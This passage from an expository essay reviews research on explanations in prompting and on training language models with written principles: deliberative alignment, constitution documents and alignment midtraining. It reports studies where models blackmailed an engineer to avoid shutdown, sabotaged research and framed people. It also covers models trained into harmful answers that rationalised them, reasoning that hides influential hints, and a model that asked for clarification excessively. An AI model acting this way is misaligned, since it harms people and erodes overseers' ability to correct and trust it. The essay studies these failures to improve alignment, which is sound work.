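To test whether an explanation had to fit its example, Dhaini and colleagues kept the examples fixed and gave each one an explanation from another example in the same dataset. Swapping human explanations changed accuracy by −10.6 points on e-SNLI and by +0.2 on ECQA. The starting point for these changes was not the accuracy in the table above. The swaps used a different set of examples, selected because the model's own explanations of them had scored highly on a measure of faithfulness. The study also reports results for the same selected examples without explanations, which allows a comparison of all three conditions:

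| Task and source of explanations | Examples only | Matching explanations | Swapped explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI, human | 73.7% | 76.2% | 65.6% |
| ECQA, human | 80.4% | 77.4% | 77.6% |
| Logical expressions, GPT-4o-mini | 73.2% | 92.6% | 74.5% |
| Sarcasm, GPT-4o-mini | 61.4% | 79.2% | 75.9% |

On e-SNLI, matching explanations raised accuracy by 2.5 points compared with no explanations, and swapped ones lowered it by 8.1 points. Most of the 10.6-point drop from matching to swapped explanations therefore comes from the harm done by wrong explanations. On ECQA, human explanations lowered accuracy by about three points whether they matched or not.

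For logical expressions, swapping the explanations removed nearly all of the gain. Pairing a correct calculation with the wrong expression could mislead a model, and the model did worse with the swapped examples than when it reasoned step by step without examples. For sarcasm, about four fifths of the gain remained. The 75.9% with swapped explanations is also very close to the 75.2% for reasoning without examples, which suggests that most of the benefit came from writing something before answering.

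Some of the results are hard to explain. On ECQA, swapping GPT-4o-mini's explanations lowered the score by 12.4 points, while swapping o3-mini's lowered it by only 0.2. The test sets are small, so I would not rely much on any single figure.

An explanation's faithfulness made little difference to its usefulness. One of the study's two measures of faithfulness tests whether a model's answer changes to match when its explanation is edited to support a different answer, which is close to a direct test of whether the model relies on the explanation. Choosing examples by this measure instead of at random raised average accuracy by only 0.9 points, and the two measures gave different results for roughly half of the explanations.

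### Stronger models

The four models in this comparison are much weaker than the best current ones, and worked examples seem to help less as models improve. In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested models with up to 72 billion weights on GSM8K and on harder competition problems. They told the models in every prompt to reason step by step, so the models wrote out their reasoning even without examples.

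After correcting an error in the marking program, Cheng and colleagues found that the stronger models did about as well or better on GSM8K without worked examples. The examples had appeared to help because of differences in answer format. The program took the last number in each response as the answer, so it misread the answers that models without examples often put in a box, as instructed. In most settings, shuffling the words of the examples or replacing every word with "XXX" also made little difference. Older and weaker models, such as Llama 2 7B, still gained from real examples after the correction, which fits the earlier results with text-davinci-002.

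Good examples can even lower the accuracy of models trained to reason at length. In *From Harm to Help*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) gave such models detailed solutions to similar problems, written by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. On problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, one worked solution lowered accuracy by roughly 6 to 16%, and three lowered it by up to 35%. The models sometimes copied steps that did not apply to the new problem, and sometimes missed a method that would have helped. Accuracy improved when the model first compared the two problems, wrote down what carried over, and then solved the new one without the example in view. GPT-4.1's accuracy on the AIME problems was 34% when it answered directly and 48% with this procedure.

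In *In-Context Examples Suppress Scientific Knowledge Recall in LLMs*, Jang, Park and colleagues (2026) gave a newer model, GPT-5.2, 60 problems from five sciences. Each required working out a hidden quantity from data and putting it into a textbook formula. Adding ten examples with answers but no explanations lowered accuracy in economics from 88.3% to 72.7% and raised it in geoscience from 55.3% to 68.7%. In all five fields, the examples led GPT-5.2 to use the formula less often and to estimate the answer from the examples' numbers more often. In one economics problem, it could derive the exact answer without examples, but with them it interpolated linearly between the two nearest ones and got the answer wrong.

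This shift away from recalling the formula persisted when the examples included full derivations, though Jang and colleagues say that omitting the derivations may have made the shift larger. They also note that examples with derivations mainly test whether a model can follow a procedure it has been shown, since only the numbers change between problems. But a derivation could also clarify something the question leaves open. In one geoscience problem, GPT-5.2 knew the right law but subtracted a change in depth where the expected answer required adding it. Examples that gave only answers let the model infer the convention from the numbers without using the law. A derivation would state the convention, so the model could keep the law and correct the sign.

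## Language models trained on written rules and the reasons for them

To make an explanation last beyond a single prompt, a developer has to train the model on it. AI companies now do this with their own documents about how their models should behave, such as safety policies and, at Anthropic, a "constitution" that describes the intended character of its model Claude. People write these documents in ordinary prose, and language models write most of the training text based on them.

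A rule in these documents can explain a model's answer, as when a model refuses a request because a policy forbids helping people hide from the police. The documents can also give the reasons for their rules. Developers hope that a model that has learned these reasons will behave well in situations that no rule or example covers.

### Learning a policy without having it in the prompt

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes how the company trained its o-series models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. The method has four steps:

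1. **Start without safety data.** OpenAI trains a reasoning model to be helpful, leaving out all examples that concern safety.
2. **Generate reasoning with the policy in view.** A program puts the relevant part of the safety policy in the prompt, along with a user's request. The model writes reasoning that refers to the policy, then an answer. A second model, which can also read the policy, scores the results, and the program discards the poor ones.
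3. **Remove the policy and train.** The program deletes the policy from the prompts. The model then learns to produce the same reasoning and answers from the requests alone, so it has to store the policy's content in its weights.
4. **Reward good answers.** The model practises by reinforcement learning, with the second model's scores as part of the reward.

In one example, a user sent o1 a coded message asking how a website could take payments that the police could not trace to its owner. The model decoded the message, reasoned that the policy did not allow it to help people evade the law, and refused.

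The policy is first part of the model's input. It then becomes part of the training target, because the model is trained to produce reasoning that uses the policy before it answers. Earlier methods, including Anthropic's Constitutional AI, used written principles only to decide which answers to reward, so the model had to infer the principles from many labelled examples. OpenAI argues that this takes more data and leaves borderline cases unclear.

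OpenAI reports that o1 resisted malicious requests better than GPT-4o and refused fewer harmless ones. This is a company's account of its own models, and the comparison does not show how much the policy contributed, because o1 differed from GPT-4o in other ways. *Safety reasoning with guidelines*, a 2025 paper, reports that training models on reasoning based on written guidelines helps them resist unfamiliar kinds of attack.

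### Good behaviour with and without ethical reasoning

In 2025 Anthropic found that language models placed in fictional dilemmas sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company tried to train this behaviour out of its own models. The main experiments measured how often Claude Sonnet 4 used blackmail, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime.

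The researchers first had Claude write thousands of similar dilemmas and trained the model on responses that avoided the misconduct. They then generated new responses with an extra instruction, such as to think carefully about the role of AI and leave final decisions to people, and deleted the instruction before training. These responses also avoided the misconduct but discussed the ethics of the situation more.

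In a third dataset, which was quite different from the tests, users faced the dilemmas and asked for advice. One was a security specialist who asked whether automated defences should be able to shut off more of a power grid without human approval. Claude wrote a response, then rewrote it to fit the relevant part of the constitution.

| Training | Rate of misconduct |
|---|---|
| No extra training | 22% |
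| Good behaviour in similar dilemmas | 15% |
| Good behaviour with more ethical reasoning | About 3% |
| The same, with about three times as much data | About 1% |
| Advice about users' dilemmas | About 1% |
| The same advice without the final rewriting | 19% |

The advice dataset contained 3 million tokens (words or parts of words), compared with about 85 million in the larger set of dilemmas. The conversations did not resemble the tests, so the model could not have improved simply by memorising what to do in the tests. The model trained on advice also did best on a broader assessment of misconduct.

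Kutasov and colleagues conclude that examples of good behaviour are often not enough and that a model has to learn why the behaviour makes sense. The drop from 15% to 3% is their best evidence for this, but the two sets of responses differed in more than their reasons. In the published samples, the model refuses to cheat in both responses, but in the one with more ethical reasoning it also plans to document the problem, object openly and go through the proper channels. The final rewriting could also have improved both the advice and the reasons for it. Kutasov and colleagues do not report a control in which irrelevant reasons replaced the ethical ones.

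### A control with a neutral sentence

de la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, ran such a control on a much simpler behaviour. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on mathematics problems whose final answers were in a box, then checked whether it also boxed its answers to other kinds of question. In some versions they added the same sentence to every training response. The figures are averages over three runs:

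| Sentence added in training | Boxed answers outside mathematics |
|---|---|
| None | 10.3% |
| A statement that the model always boxes its final answer | 94.5% |
| "This is one question from a larger set of problems." | 62.5% |

The neutral sentence produced about three fifths of the gain, and de la Fuente and Conmy cannot explain why. Other neutral sentences helped less, with the lowest rate at 21.5%. The content of the real sentence mattered, but a comparison without the neutral sentences would have made it look more important than it was.

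The real sentence also states a general rule, not a reason for it. A model that has just written that it always boxes its answers will tend to do so. This does not fully explain the effect, because the effect remained when the sentence appeared at different points in the response.

A second experiment kept the advice the same and varied the reasons. Some training responses to everyday questions, on subjects such as food and pest control, gave animal suffering as a reason for their recommendations, while others gave practical reasons for the same recommendations. Models trained on the first kind expressed more concern for animals when answering new questions. However, the score measured the concern they expressed, so a model could raise it by repeating the kind of reason it had learned to write, even if its recommendations stayed the same.

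### Documents that describe and justify values

Developers can also teach a model values through documents instead of conversations. They write a statement of the intended values and the reasons for them. A language model expands this into thousands of texts, such as blog posts, podcast transcripts and short stories, and then criticises and rewrites them. The model being trained learns to predict these texts word by word, as it does with web pages, usually before it learns to hold conversations.

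Kutasov and colleagues found that training on a large set of documents about Claude's constitution, together with stories about well-behaved AIs, reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The stories described the characters' reasons as well as their actions, but the comparison was with a model trained on none of these texts, so it doesn't show whether the reasons mattered. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might be enough. In another experiment, the benefits of the constitution documents persisted through later reinforcement learning.

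OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, describes a test with a stronger control. OpenAI trained one copy of a model on 230,000 documents about AIs that behave well, a second on the same number about AIs that behave badly, and a third on neither set. Both sets explained why the AIs had rejected the alternative. OpenAI then trained all three copies to reason about mathematics and code, without any safety training.

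The copy trained on documents about good behaviour did best on multiple-choice questions close to the documents. Across seven tests in conversation, it scored about the same as the copy trained on documents about bad behaviour on five, better on a blackmail test, and worse on a test of concern for people's well-being. Both copies did at least as well as the third on all seven tests. When the models acted as agents, the three did not differ significantly on average.

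The documents' content probably wasn't the main cause of the gains, as with the inverted image regions that helped as much as human ones. OpenAI suggests that both sets of documents may have helped by drawing the model's attention to AI misconduct. But these documents were fictional scenarios and did not set out the model's own principles, so the result does not rule out a benefit from documents like Anthropic's.

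### Two motives for the same choice

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, varied the motive and kept the examples fixed. They invented a world in which AI clerks assign trading voyages to ships' crews. They trained some models on documents about clerks who follow a Charter, which gives each voyage to the qualified crew that has had the fewest voyages that year and has further rules for ties. They trained others on documents about clerks who maximise profit and choose the cheapest crew.

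All the models then trained on the same 8,192 assignments, in which the Charter and the profit motive always led to the same choice. As in the two-feature example, the labels could not show which rule was right. The researchers tested the models on assignments where the two motives led to different choices. They also repeated the training after replacing 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured the opposite motive. These are the results for GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion weights:

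| Motive in the documents | Followed it after identical examples | Followed it after 2% opposing examples |
|---|---|---|
| Charter | 90% | 13% |
| Profit | 92% | 46% |

Changing the motive in the documents reversed the model's choices, even though the examples were identical. The model therefore relied on the reason it was given, in the same sense that the game-playing agents relied on whichever feature their explanations mentioned.

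The effect of the 164 examples is less surprising given that they were the only ones that distinguished the two motives, as the input (1, 0) did in the two-feature example. But a company's training data may well contain a few examples that conflict with its principles, and in this experiment such examples outweighed documents totalling 190 million tokens.

Baines and colleagues also tested whether a model would follow rules it had read about but never practised. In this experiment, the examples demonstrated five of the Charter's seven clauses. On the other two, GLM-4.5-Air followed the Charter 53% of the time if it had read the documents and 19% if it had not. For a smaller model, the figures were 37% and 26%. The gains shrank when the documents described those two clauses without showing clerks applying them, so part of the benefit came from worked examples within the documents. The researchers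 trained most versions only once, and the task is far simpler than deciding how to treat people.

### The same rules with different reasons

The documents in that experiment paired different motives with different rules. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) kept the rules fixed and varied only the reasons. It used three constitutions for gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. Each told the model to avoid harm, be honest, never game an evaluation, prefer certain cheeses and favour America. One gave no reasons, another said that the rules applied because the constitution assigned them, and the third derived the other four rules from the one about America. For example, the third told the model to avoid harm because America's lead in AI depends on the world trusting American AI.

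The researchers trained a model on each constitution using documents, sample answers and reinforcement learning. When they asked the models to explain a choice, the one with assigned rules cited its constitution and the one with the American reasons cited benefits to America. But the reasons made little difference to how the models behaved. On a test like Anthropic's dilemmas, the model with American reasons took harmful actions about as often as the original gpt-oss-20b, and the other two did so somewhat more often. That difference is weak evidence for giving reasons, because each constitution had only one training run.

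Khursheed and colleagues then rewarded the models for breaking the rule against harm when a request came in a particular format. Halfway through this training, the models with constitutions gave harmful answers to 60% of such requests, compared with 82% for gpt-oss-20b after the same training. By the end there was almost no difference. The delay was about as long for a model whose constitution left out the rule against harm, so the rule itself did not cause it.

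These results suggest that not every reason makes a rule more robust, but good reasons might still help. National advantage is an odd reason to be honest, and a model with 20 billion weights may benefit less from reasons than a larger one would.

### Reciting a principle without acting on it

By the end of that training, the reward had changed how the models with constitutions behaved, but their reasoning still referred to their rules. In 92% of their harmful answers, it argued that the rules did not apply, compared with 34% for gpt-oss-20b. One model dismissed a shiv, a home-made knife, as "just a small weapon". The model with American reasons made such arguments about as often as the others.

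The trading clerks' choices also differed from what they said. After the 164 opposing examples, the model that had read about the Charter mostly chose by profit, but in conversation it still endorsed the Charter about as often as before. In another experiment, a model that learned the task by reinforcement learning sometimes quoted the Charter in its reasoning and then chose the cheapest crew. Baines and colleagues could not tell whether it had forgotten some of the rules or ignored them.

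Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* reports that early versions of Gemini 3 Flash trained on documents could list the intended traits but did not reliably show them in conversation. Anthropic's results are more encouraging, since its experimental models that recalled the constitution better also tended to blackmail less. But some of these models had trained on far more documents than others, and the extra training could have improved both recall and behavior without one causing the other.

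### What written reasoning leaves out

Deliberative alignment trains a model to cite its policy, but a citation does not prove that the policy determined the answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) measured how often models' reasoning leaves out something that did affect their answers. Young gave 12 open reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions, with and without hints that pointed to an answer, and checked whether the reasoning acknowledged a hint when it changed the model's answer.

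The rate at which models acknowledged the hints ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. It was 53.9% for hints that appealed to a model's tendency to agree with the user. A simple keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only 28.6% of the final answers, so someone who reads only the answers would miss most of them. All these rates depend on the counting method, and three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

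*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint, since it may omit one influence and still report others that mattered. Such omissions are still a problem when using the reasoning to check whether a model follows its principles, because the omitted influence could be the decisive one.

A more direct test of deliberative alignment would be to change a clause of the policy, repeat the training, and see whether the answers change where they should. Baines and colleagues did something similar by changing the motive in their documents.

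### Reasons, rules and demonstrations

Anthropic argues that models should be taught reasons because nobody can train a model on every situation it will face. Kutasov and colleagues still favour combining principles with demonstrations, and do not expect either to stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewards cheating.

The Model Spec, OpenAI's public account of how its models should behave, contains both background values and rules. The company's *Our approach to the Model Spec* argues that legible rules give people something concrete to examine, question and improve. That would be an advantage even if models learned no better from rules than from examples.

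Google DeepMind had more success training Gemini on demonstrations than on documents. Its researchers generated sample conversations in which Gemini showed the intended traits without referring to the document that described them. Training on these conversations improved behaviour in tests quite unlike them. Training on documents took many weeks to get right and often damaged the model's other abilities.

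A model can also learn the wrong lesson from demonstrations. In one early dataset, Gemini asked for clarification whenever a question was unclear. Each example was reasonable, but the trained model asked for clarification all the time, even when the question was "What is 1+1?". The document that later worked best included explanations of when a trait should not apply and how to weigh traits against each other. The researchers suspect that these explanations helped, but they did not test their effect separately.
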